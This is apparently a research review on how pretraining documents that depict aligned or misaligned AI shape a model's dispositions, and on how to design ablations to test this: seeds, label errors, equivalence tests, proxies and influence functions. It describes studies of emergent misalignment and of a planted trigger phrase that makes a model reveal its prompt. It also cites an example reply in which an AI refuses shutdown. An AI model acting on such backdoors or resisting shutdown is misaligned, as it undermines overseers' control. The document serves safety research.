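Google DeepMind checked the traits it had trained into Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, using four safety tests chosen to look unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditor has five turns to make the model violate a particular trait and can adapt its strategy after each turn. In the other two, the model has tools and either is under pressure to meet a performance target or faces a threat to its autonomy.

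The documents improved results on most of these tests, and the benefit often added to that of chat examples. This is a better result than OpenAI's on tests of similar realism. The documents described Gemini itself, and the researchers followed them with chats that demonstrated the same traits, so the later training supported the documents. The researchers didn't compare good traits with bad ones, and they report no reinforcement learning after the documents.

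The team got no positive results from documents for many weeks, and many of its attempts badly damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, although the team didn't test each change separately. A published success that follows many failed attempts is weaker evidence than one from a fixed plan. The team also used the auditor to improve its method, so the other three tests are better evidence than the auditor's results that the traits generalise.

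Lost abilities can also distort safety tests. Some of the models became worse at using tools because their synthetic chats contained no tool calls. When a test asks a model to do something harmful with a tool, failing to call the tool can look like refusing, and a model that can't use it may invent an excuse that sounds principled. OpenAI compared its three models on science questions and programming contests, but a model can do well on both and still handle tools badly. An agentic test of a category therefore also needs harmless tasks with the same tools, to distinguish refusal from inability.

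Google DeepMind's researchers also point out that some traits barely show in a single reply. For example, a model that abandons its view whenever a user objects can look honest until that happens. Tice and colleagues asked only single-turn questions, so they could not test whether a category of documents affects this kind of weakness.

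## When a category shows no effect, is the category wrong or the experiment too small?

On average across OpenAI's agentic tests, the models trained on aligned documents, on misaligned documents and on neither had statistically indistinguishable scores. Perhaps how AIs behave in those documents doesn't affect how a model behaves in long tasks with tools. But OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, on at most 340 million tokens of documents, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

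A null result like this one has at least seven possible causes. Anyone who wants to drop a category because of it has to rule out six of them, and each calls for a different run or check:

| Possible cause | Next step | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The category is irrelevant | Add seeds, and test a distinction known to matter in the same set-up | The known distinction has its usual effect, and the new one stays within a preset margin |
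| Annotators mislabelled documents | Relabel carefully, then train on the corrected sets | An effect appears at the same dose |
| The dose was too low | Add more distinct documents with the same labels | An effect appears at the higher dose |
| A filter left too much behind | Add the category to a corpus that has none of it | Even a small dose has an effect |
| There were too few seeds | Repeat the same runs with new seeds | The estimate settles on a difference other than zero |
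| The model was too small | Train a larger model on the same documents | Only the larger model shows an effect |
| The test missed the disposition | Give the existing models other tests | The models differ on another test of the same disposition |

It makes sense to start with new tests, at the bottom of the table, because they need no new training. Relabelling should come before raising the dose. With ten times as many documents, even a badly sorted category contains ten times as many correctly sorted ones, so a higher dose can reveal an effect that poor labels had hidden. A team that raises the dose first may conclude that the original dose was too small and keep the bad labels.

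Testing a distinction known to matter guards against several of these causes at once. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they route each token to specialised parts of the network. Several closely related designs performed equivalently, but a different kind of router was clearly better, so the test could detect a difference.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues includes a similar check. Their misaligned documents left the rate on the textbook questions at 40%, but the same amount of aligned documents cut it to 6% in a model of the same size. Model size and the choice of test therefore can't explain the null result on their own.

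### How much identical runs differ

Suppose that misalignment rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and that each arm of a comparison has n runs. The smallest true difference that the experiment will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to detect a true difference 80% of the time. If σ is 3 points, three runs per arm can detect a difference of about 7 points, and ten runs a difference of about 4. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many runs.

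This formula understates the detectable difference for small experiments because it treats σ as known. With three runs per arm, researchers have to estimate σ from the same six runs, and accounting for this with a t-test raises the detectable difference to about 9 points. With ten runs per arm, the correction makes little difference.

Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents raised the rate on the article questions by 6 points, from 44.7% to 50.8%. Each figure comes from one run, and the error bars reflect only variation across eight versions of the prompt. If the standard deviation between runs, σ, were 3 points, two runs on identical text would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. The result is statistically significant only if σ is below about 2.2 points. Their larger effects would remain significant at higher values of σ, up to 5 points for the 14-point effect of filtering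 and almost 13 points for the 36-point effect of the aligned documents.

Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to run more seeds, and they cite research that found training to be surprisingly stable. One of the studies they cite, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), examined ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and prediction error had spiked in both during training.

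Stable averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of models that differed only in their seed, agreement (kappa) was about 0.5. Measures of gender bias, the closest thing in the study to a disposition, varied widely. They attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. That may be right, but the noise is just as much of a problem for anyone comparing two runs with such a test.

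*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has the most relevant figures for Tice and colleagues' models. It reports results from ten models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure came from a benchmark with only 100 questions, and every benchmark with more than 1,000 questions stayed below 1 point. If scores on the misalignment questions vary between seeds about as much as scores on those benchmarks, the 6-point effect is probably real.

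Madaan and colleagues' results may not apply here, though, because they changed only the initial weights and kept the training text in the same order. Tice and colleagues' models with documents added throughout training also had a different order from the unfiltered model. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, is less reassuring because the accuracy of its 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when only the initial weights changed.

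The amount of noise also depends on what researchers measure, even within the same set of models:

- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a model with 3 billion parameters varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds. But the effect of an early training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have given either sign.
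- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds for a fine-tuned model with 35 billion parameters, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. Yet the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, with all three seeds. With 4.4 points of noise, detecting a 6-point effect would take nine runs per arm.
- Kumar and colleagues measured Machiavellian answers with a standard error of 1 point or less. When the same models could give away money with no chance of a return, the antisocial model gave $3.02, with a standard error of $2.29. A comparison with the model trained on misaligned AIs could reliably detect only a difference of more than $8, out of a possible $10.

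A low p-value from a single pair of training runs doesn't show that the result would recur if the models were trained again, because it only accounts for variation in those two models' answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares copies of existing models trained on secure or insecure code, with two seeds for each. Three models showed a significant loss of alignment from insecure code with one seed but not with the other. In Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code made the model slightly less aligned with one seed and slightly more aligned with the other, and the second result had a p-value of 0.038.

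Scoring answers differently may reduce the noise without more training. Madaan and colleagues recommend using the probability that a model gives to an answer, instead of only counting whether it picks that answer. On COPA, the benchmark with 100 questions, this raised the ratio of score to noise from about 14 to 46, after subtracting the 50% that guessing would score on either scale. Without that subtraction, the ratio rises from 39 to 662, which overstates the gain. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, simple counting does better. Rescoring the models that Tice and colleagues released would still be worthwhile.

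A few seeds are enough to detect a large effect. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web text by training five 400-million-parameter models on each resulting corpus. The averages differed by about three standard deviations, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. Five seeds per corpus were plenty for a difference that large, but would usually be too few to detect a difference of one standard deviation.

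### Mislabelled documents

Suppose that researchers compare a corpus labelled "misaligned AI" with one labelled "other", but only 80% of the documents in the first truly belong to the category, and 10% of those in the second do too. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose,

measured difference = (0.8 − 0.1) × true difference

If labeling errors make a true difference of 10 points appear as 7, an experiment needs roughly twice as many runs to detect it, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. With a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, detecting a 6-point effect takes four runs per arm with perfect labels and eight with labels this inaccurate.

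Labeling errors shrink the measured effect much more when a category is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the stories in which an AI deceives its overseers and wrongly flags only 5% of other documents. If such stories make up 1% of the corpus, only about 15% of the flagged documents belong to the category. An experiment on the flagged set would then measure a true 10-point effect as about 1.5 points, and few teams could do enough runs to detect that.

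Saturation makes label errors even more damaging. The saturating curve from the earlier filter example reaches 7 points at a dose of 0.1% and 10 points at 1%. If each corpus supplies 1% of the training text, the mislabelled corpora contain true doses of 0.8% and 0.1%. The models would differ by about 3 points instead of 7, because the few stray documents in the "other" corpus already produce most of the effect.

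Label errors are also unlikely to be random. Annotators might mostly miss borderline stories, like the version of Marrow that lies to protect patients. The loss is smaller than the formula suggests if a model learns little from those stories, but larger if it learns most from subtle deception, which annotators also tend to miss.

Careful readers can estimate the two shares by relabelling a few hundred documents from each corpus. Researchers can then divide the measured difference by the resulting figure, such as 0.7. They have to divide the margin of error by the same figure, so the correction can't turn a null result into a finding, but it does show how large an effect the experiment might have missed.

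Writing documents to express a chosen motive largely avoids mislabelling. Kumar and colleagues' documents almost always expressed the intended motive, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain any null result in their study. In an experiment that sorts natural web pages, mislabelling remains a plausible explanation.

### What a filter leaves behind

Even with accurate labels, an ablation can fail to show an effect if the filter misses some documents. On the same saturating curve, a filter that misses a tenth of the documents removes only 3 of the 10 points. With a σ of 3, three runs per arm would detect that drop less than a quarter of the time, and 80% power would take sixteen runs per arm. A team could easily conclude that a category with a 10-point effect is harmless.

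Kumar and colleagues' dose series suggests that a filtering experiment could understate a category's effect in real models. A hundredth of the full dose produced about 60% of the effect on beliefs about AI users, so a filter that removed 99% of the antisocial text would have removed only about 40% of that effect. Effects on other dispositions may level off at higher doses, or not at all.

Researchers can test for saturation by adding small amounts of the category to a corpus that contains almost none of it. For misaligned AIs, this means training a model on filtered text plus documents that depict misaligned AIs. Tice and colleagues' tables don't include such a model. If natural text already contains enough of these depictions to saturate the effect, the documents should raise the model's misalignment rate more when added to the filtered corpus than they did when added to the unfiltered one.

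### Small models and insensitive tests

Some effects appear only in large models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on insecure code lowered alignment with both seeds only in the models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. No model with 8 billion parameters or fewer showed a significant effect. A model with 120 billion parameters didn't either, so size isn't the whole explanation. Still, a null result in a small model is a weak reason to drop a category that a developer would use to filter text for a much larger model.

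Researchers often have to choose between model size and the number of comparisons. Tice and colleagues chose to train several small models instead of a few capable ones so that they could test more kinds of training text. The small models can't handle long contexts or tools well enough for realistic agentic tests, so the researchers had to measure behaviour with two-option questions.

A test can also hide a difference when every model scores near the bottom or the top. In Kumar and colleagues' fishing simulation, groups of five antisocial agents emptied the lake in all 15 runs and lasted 1.1 months on average. Groups of five agents trained on documents about misaligned AIs also emptied it in all 15 runs and lasted 1.5 months. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that the two corpora have the same effect. But groups with a single trained agent lasted 3.7 months on average if that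 agent was antisocial and 6.8 months if it was trained on the documents about misaligned AIs.

### What a full programme would cost

At the price of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, about 20,000 H100-hours each, testing a scheme with ten categories would cost:

| Programme | Runs | H100-hours | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out each category in turn, three seeds each, plus three baseline runs | 33 | 660,000 | 4 weeks |
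| The same with ten seeds | 110 | 2.2 million | 3 months |
| Every combination of the ten categories, three seeds each | 3,072 | 61 million | 7 years |

The smallest programme could detect only effects of at least 7 to 9 points, if σ is 3. Even if none of the ten categories had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be roughly 30%, or 40% if each category had its own baseline runs instead of sharing the same three. A stricter threshold that keeps this chance near 5% would raise the smallest detectable effect from 7 points to about 9, before any correction for having few seeds.

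With the same budget, the experiment could detect smaller differences if each of 32 runs left out a different half of the categories, chosen so that every category is present in 16 runs and absent from 16. Every comparison would then use all 32 runs, and the detectable difference would fall to about 3 points. This works well only if the categories' effects are roughly additive, and those of genre and behaviour may not be.

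A team with a limited budget will test broad distinctions and leave out fine ones, which take more runs to detect and are harder to label. If σ is 3 points and already known from other runs, one run per arm is enough to detect a 14-point effect like the one Tice and colleagues found for their filter. Detecting a 4-point difference between two halves of the filtered text would take nine runs per arm, or 360,000 H100-hours for a single split. A keyword list can find text about AI, but it can't tell whether a novel portrays its AI favourably.

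A whole scheme can look validated when only some of its categories have been tested. Suppose a scheme records topic, behaviour, genre and endorsement, and its designers cite Tice and colleagues' experiments in support. Tice and colleagues used their full pretraining runs to test topic and behaviour. They tested genre only with two story collections that differ from the other documents in many ways, and they did not test endorsement. The good results for behaviour are therefore no evidence for the endorsement category.

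The designers could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing two facts about each distinction: whether anyone has tested it, and the smallest difference that the test could have detected. Readers could then tell an untested distinction from one that a weak experiment failed to support. (Kumar and colleagues could afford three seeds and several control corpora because each of their runs took only 22 to 30 hours on one graphics chip. Whether such short runs can stand in for pretraining is a separate question.)

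### When to merge two categories

Researchers can't show that a distinction is irrelevant with a standard significance test; they need a different one. The standard test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small experiment may find none even when there is a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model changes its answers, made this commitment before the results were known: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

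Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin m, the largest difference that they are willing to ignore. They then test whether the data rule out a difference of +m or more, and whether they rule out a difference of −m or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m, and only then should they merge the categories. With a margin of 5 points, the decisions would look like this:

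| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Decision |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | Merge |
| 1 to 4 | Merge, because the difference is real but too small to matter |
| 6 to 12 | Keep the categories separate |
| −4 to 9 | Undecided, so keep them separate for now |

*NOLLI* (2026) gives an example of the case in the second row. It compares models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models had statistically detectable differences between the languages, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so the two versions still counted as equivalent.

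The margin needs a justification from outside the experiment. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gaps already known to matter were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

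The result of an equivalence test can depend heavily on the margin chosen. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a strict margin, and all ten were equivalent at a margin 50% larger. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support. This helps readers who would set different margins, but anyone who merges two categories still has to choose a margin.

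For misalignment rates, the margin should also depend on the starting level. Five points may be reasonable for a base model that chooses the misaligned action 40% of the time, but for an assistant that does so 1% of the time, it would allow a rise to 6%. The margin should also be smaller when there are label errors. If these shrink the measured difference to 0.7 of the true one, a 5-point margin for the true effect becomes 3.5 points for the measured effect.

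Showing that a category is irrelevant usually costs more than showing that it matters. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per arm that gives an 80% chance of a successful equivalence test is about

runs per arm = 17.1 × (σ/m)²

With a standard deviation of 3 points, a 5-point margin requires seven runs per arm and a 3-point margin requires eighteen. If each run used as much compute as Tice and colleagues' runs, testing whether one pair of categories can be merged at the 3-point margin would take 720,000 H100-hours. That is more than the smallest programme for all ten categories would use.

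Tice and colleagues' null result on the textbook questions shows how much the seeds matter. The misalignment rate was 39.6% with ordinary text and 40.1% with added misaligned documents, with standard errors across prompts of about 2 points and 1 point. An equivalence margin of 5 points would be about a seventh of the gap in misalignment rates between their aligned and misaligned documents on these questions. Because the result is already known, applying this margin can only illustrate the method. If prompts were the only source of error, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 4 points. That is inside the margin, so misaligned documents would count as equivalent to ordinary text on this test.

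But each rate comes from a single run. If σ is 3 points, the interval widens to about −7 to 8, and the result is inconclusive. The interval stays inside the margin only if σ is below about 1.1 points. It was that low on Madaan and colleagues' larger benchmarks, but nobody has measured how much scores on these questions vary between seeds. Three or four more runs of the unfiltered model would give a rough estimate and make every other comparison in the study easier to interpret.

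Even a narrow interval wouldn't justify merging misaligned documents with ordinary text here, because the finding has to hold across settings. When Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only late in training, the textbook rate rose to 60% or more. A developer who had merged the categories because of the first result would have missed an effect of at least 20 points.

Whether two categories can be treated as equivalent can also depend on the disposition being measured. Models trained on Kumar and colleagues' two antisocial corpora, one of which keeps the assistant neutral, gave Machiavellian answers 96% and 95% of the time. The 90% interval, which allows for there being only three seeds, extends about 3 points either side of that 1-point difference, so it lies inside a 5-point margin. The psychopathy rates were 96% and 90%, and the interval for that difference extends well beyond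 the margin. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that the corpora are equivalent, and both models score so close to 100% on Machiavellianism that the test leaves little room for a difference. A developer who cared only about manipulation might merge the two kinds of document, but one who also cared about callousness should keep them separate.

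## Can cheaper methods stand in for full training runs?

Testing whether to merge a single pair of categories can take hundreds of thousands of H100-hours, so few teams will test more than one or two pairs by pretraining. They could save compute by training smaller models, testing several pairs in one run, or estimating a document's effect without retraining. Researchers developed most of these methods to raise benchmark scores or clean up fine-tuning data. Nobody seems to have checked any of them against pretraining runs that vary how documents depict AI.

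### Smaller models

Developers often compare two corpora by training a small model on each, assuming that the better corpus for a small model is also better for a large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by pretraining 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They ranked the corpora by the small models' average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then counted how often that ranking picked the better of two corpora for the largest models. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training each of these models took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, because they were smaller and trained on proportionally less text.

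Extrapolating from several small sizes did no better than using one for the same compute. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions by scoring small models on the probability they gave to the right answer. Several benchmarks then became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute, though others stayed unpredictable until the runs were nearly as large as the target. Predictions were generally better when results varied little between seeds and a lot between corpora. Small models should therefore work best for broad distinctions, such as aligned versus misaligned documents, and worst for fine ones, where a low-compute test is most needed. A ranking also leaves out the size of each difference, which researchers need to know before they merge two categories.

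*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) is one attempt to improve on this. It uses models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank the same 25 corpora for a model with 1.2 billion.

Small changes to the training settings can reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original corpus won at one learning rate, and the other version won at a slightly higher one. A single training step shows why. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the error on test text by roughly

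change in test error ≈ −η · (g_test · g_train) + (η²/2) · g_trainᵀ H g_train

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients of the error on the training and test text, and H describes how the test error curves as the weights change. The first term measures whether training on the corpus moves the weights in a direction that lowers the test error. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can outweigh the first when the rate is high. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a tiny learning rate. Across 23 corpora, this raised the rank correlation with carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95.

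Training at a tiny learning rate may not work for studying dispositions, because the model learns very little. If it can't follow a scenario about an AI and its overseers, its answers won't reveal much about its tendencies.

The best number of repetitions can also change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better when Wikipedia-derived text appeared 36 times rather than 24, but a model with 80 million did better with 24. This matters for rare categories, where an experimenter may have to repeat the few available documents to reach the intended dose.

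Some effects may not appear in small models, as happened with Baines and colleagues' documents and with insecure code. If no corpus affects the small model, it can't be used to rank the corpora. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful advice misaligned every model tested, including one with only 1 billion parameters, so the smallest usable model depends on the data and the disposition. To find the smallest usable model for AI depictions, someone could train models of several sizes on Tice and colleagues' released documents and check at what size the models first rank in the same order as the 6.9-billion-parameter ones.

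### Judging categories by their results

Researchers have already used small models to test how different categories of web text affect training. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) designed 24 categories for a web page's topic, such as health or history, and 24 for its format, such as tutorial or academic writing. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

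For each set of categories, they trained 512 models with 50 million parameters on different mixtures. They fitted a statistical model that predicts performance on two benchmarks from the mixture, searched for the best mixture, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 512 small runs together took slightly less compute than the one final run. As a comparison, they repeated the procedure with 24 clusters that an algorithm had formed without any human definitions. These are the final models' average scores on nine benchmarks:

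| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original mixture | 51.6 |
| Reweighted by automatic clusters | 53.2 |
| Reweighted by format | 53.4 |
| Reweighted by topic | 53.7 |
| Reweighted by topic and format | 54.6 |

The automatic clusters did almost as well as either set of human categories. A gain from reweighting therefore shows that a set of categories is useful, but not that its boundaries are in the right places. Validating a scheme for AI depictions this way should include a comparison with automatic clusters. The clusters mostly matched topic and largely did not reflect format, and combining topic with format gave the largest gain, so the human categories may capture something that the clusters do not.

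Wettig and colleagues multiplied the best proportions for topics by the best proportions for formats, because searching all 576 combinations would have taken too much compute. This shortcut assumes that topic and format act independently, which may not be true of behaviour and genre in stories about AI. The best mixture also depended on the benchmark, with more science pages and academic writing for one and more tutorials and pages about hobbies for the other.

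Researchers could adapt the method to AI depictions by replacing the benchmarks with the probability that a model assigns to the aligned action in a scenario. But in a model with 50 million parameters, that probability may mostly reflect whether the wording resembles phrases in the training documents.

### Getting more from each run

*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to save compute by reusing training runs. The researchers divide a corpus into parts and train a separate copy of a partly trained model on each. To approximate a model trained on several parts together, they average the weights of the copies trained on those parts. With a corpus divided into ten parts, they can estimate the results of more than a thousand combinations by training only ten copies.

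A test of model averaging used scientific papers from 22 fields and models with 130 million parameters. For 14 pairs of fields, it compared how well averaged models and models trained on both fields predicted other kinds of text. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. Covering all 231 pairs would take 640 GPU-hours with averaging, compared with 2,688 for training on every pair. The small averaged models' scores also had a correlation of 0.93 with the results of models with 1.1 billion parameters.

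All the copies shared 42 billion tokens of earlier training, and Na and colleagues don't know how much of that the method needs. They also compared only mixtures with the same number of parts, whereas an ablation compares, for example, ten categories with nine. They measured only how well a model predicts text, and their results may not hold for dispositions. If a model becomes deceptive only after training on enough documents of one kind, averaging its weights with those of nine other models could remove the tendency.

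In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead put ten experiments into a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. One experiment added texts about fictional entities to measure how often a model has to see a fact to learn it. Another planted a trigger phrase that makes the model reveal its prompt, and a third leaked answers to benchmark questions. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies and reproduced their findings. On benchmark questions that the experiments didn't touch, the model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without them.

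The experiments must not interact. If Y_i is the outcome of experiment i, the formal condition is that

Y_i with experiment i alone has the same distribution as Y_i with experiment i and any of the others

Before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk check whether any experiment affects another's outcome. For each experiment, they take a partly trained model, train it briefly on text that is about 1% data from that experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no such effects among their ten experiments. But training on the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, raised the score on another, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points.

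Categories of AI depictions are likely to behave like the benchmarks. Each of the ten experiments had its own outcome, such as knowledge of an invented entity, but stories about treacherous machines and reports about honest ones would both affect the same misalignment rate. We couldn't tell from a single model how much each contributed. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours.

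Researchers might get around this by inventing a different AI for each category. All the fiction could be about an AI called Marrow, for example, and all the news reports about an AI with another name. Researchers could then test the model under each name. But this works only if models learn about each AI separately, and nobody has established that they do.

The grid, with categories of documents as rows and dispositions as columns, could be useful even without the combined run. Each row would take only a short run, and categories with similar rows would be candidates for merging. However, these runs test only text added late in training, which can have the opposite effect to the same text spread throughout training.

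### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Training-data attribution starts from a trained model's behaviour and estimates how much each document contributed to it. The classic tool is the influence function. Suppose document m counts for slightly more in training, so that its weight w_m rises a little. The effect on a behaviour φ, such as the probability of a reply that refuses shutdown, is approximately

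dφ/dw_m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m

The last term, ∇ℓ_m, is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the document. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the whole corpus rises as the weights move in each direction, so multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks any movement that would make the model worse at predicting the rest of the corpus. ∇φ is the direction that increases the behaviour fastest. A document therefore gets a high score if training on it moves the weights towards the behaviour. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

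Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the pretraining text that most encouraged a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it enjoys living and learning. The top result for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay, as the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis would predict. But another top result was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake, and a separate search found a monologue in which a chronically ill person's body parts argue with one another. Neither passage is about AI, so a scheme that labels only depictions of AI would miss both.

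In a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked documents shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. One was about bishops in colonial America. A small model may therefore be a poor guide to which documents influence a large one.

The Hal result is only a lead, because Grosse and colleagues searched a fraction of the corpus and warn that influence functions have matched the results of real retraining poorly. Paulo and colleagues did check their scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, estimated how much each example contributed to misaligned answers on other subjects, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. They repeated each experiment with 12 seeds:

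| Examples removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | almost unchanged |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth rated least harmful | about 47% |

The harmfulness ratings came from WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings. A more accurate label is therefore not necessarily better for choosing what to remove.

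Examples that shared the label "bad advice" also differed greatly in their effect on the model. Training on the most influential tenth of the examples produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The researchers had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they can't convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

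The scores also depend on the model. Influence scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. Scores from one model were usually still useful for filtering data for another, but less useful than the second model's own scores.

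Scoring takes much less compute than pretraining. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026), scoring 1,000 fine-tuning examples with influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian. At that speed, a million similar examples would take about 13 days on the same hardware. A shortcut that measures how strongly each example activates an internal direction associated with an "evil" persona was 20 times faster. It worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed entirely when the harmful examples were wrong answers to maths problems.

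These experiments traced misbehaviour to fine-tuning examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace it to ordinary web pages. They identified features of a model's internal activity that become stronger after training on harmful advice, and found that artificially activating some of them was enough to produce misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. Many were descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and domination, or sarcastic opinion pieces. Documents of these kinds need not mention AI.

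Fine-tuning finished assistants on up to 1,000 of these documents, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable questions, produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time and often made the models incoherent. A language model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on those produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, with few incoherent answers. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random web pages instead, so the documents' content affected the results as well as their form.

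Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational because a page can activate a feature without having helped create it. They would have to filter such pages out of pretraining to see whether the feature still forms. The weak effect of the human-written pages doesn't rule out an effect in pretraining, since the researchers trained finished assistants, which are built for questions and answers.

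### Averaging scores within a label

Influence scores could also provide a cheap test of a label. If small effects add up, moving a share d of the corpus from category b to category a changes the behaviour by about

d × (average influence of a − average influence of b)

with both averages taken per token. This approximates the result of a split or swap. It also has an advantage over training runs, which give one score per model. With a score for every document, researchers could adjust for length, genre and tone afterwards, as Fong and Grimmer did with tweets.

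The closest precedent is an experiment by Kowal and colleagues, who grouped fine-tuning examples by features that a second model detected in the text, such as conspiracy theories or criminality. They added up the influence within each group, removed the groups with the highest totals and retrained. This reduced the measured "evil" trait, so group totals can predict some effects of real training. Nobody seems to have done the same with labels that people assigned to depictions of AI, rather than a model's internal features.

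Saturation is the biggest problem. An influence score measures the effect of a small change to the current corpus, but an ablation removes a whole category. On the saturating curve from the earlier filter example, at a dose of 1%, the misalignment rate rises by only about 0.5 points per percentage point of dose. Perfect influence scores would therefore predict that removing the category lowers the rate by half a point, when the true drop is 10 points.

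A small difference between the averages is therefore no reason to merge two labels, but a large one is a good reason to test the distinction with full training runs, particularly if the difference appears in several models and is much larger than the difference between random groups of documents.

### Predicting effects from a model's internal activity

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict how training on one value affects others. It studied values in fine-tuning data, not depictions of AI, but its results bear on whether categories that seem similar to a reader also have similar effects.

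They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 49 of them, they trained separate copies of four base models, using either preferred replies or example conversations that express the value. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, in 11,188 scenarios where two values recommend different actions. If a model acts on a value in a share a of scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the spread to that value is

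G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

For example, if training on honesty raised a model's respect for privacy from 60% to 70%, G would be 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap.

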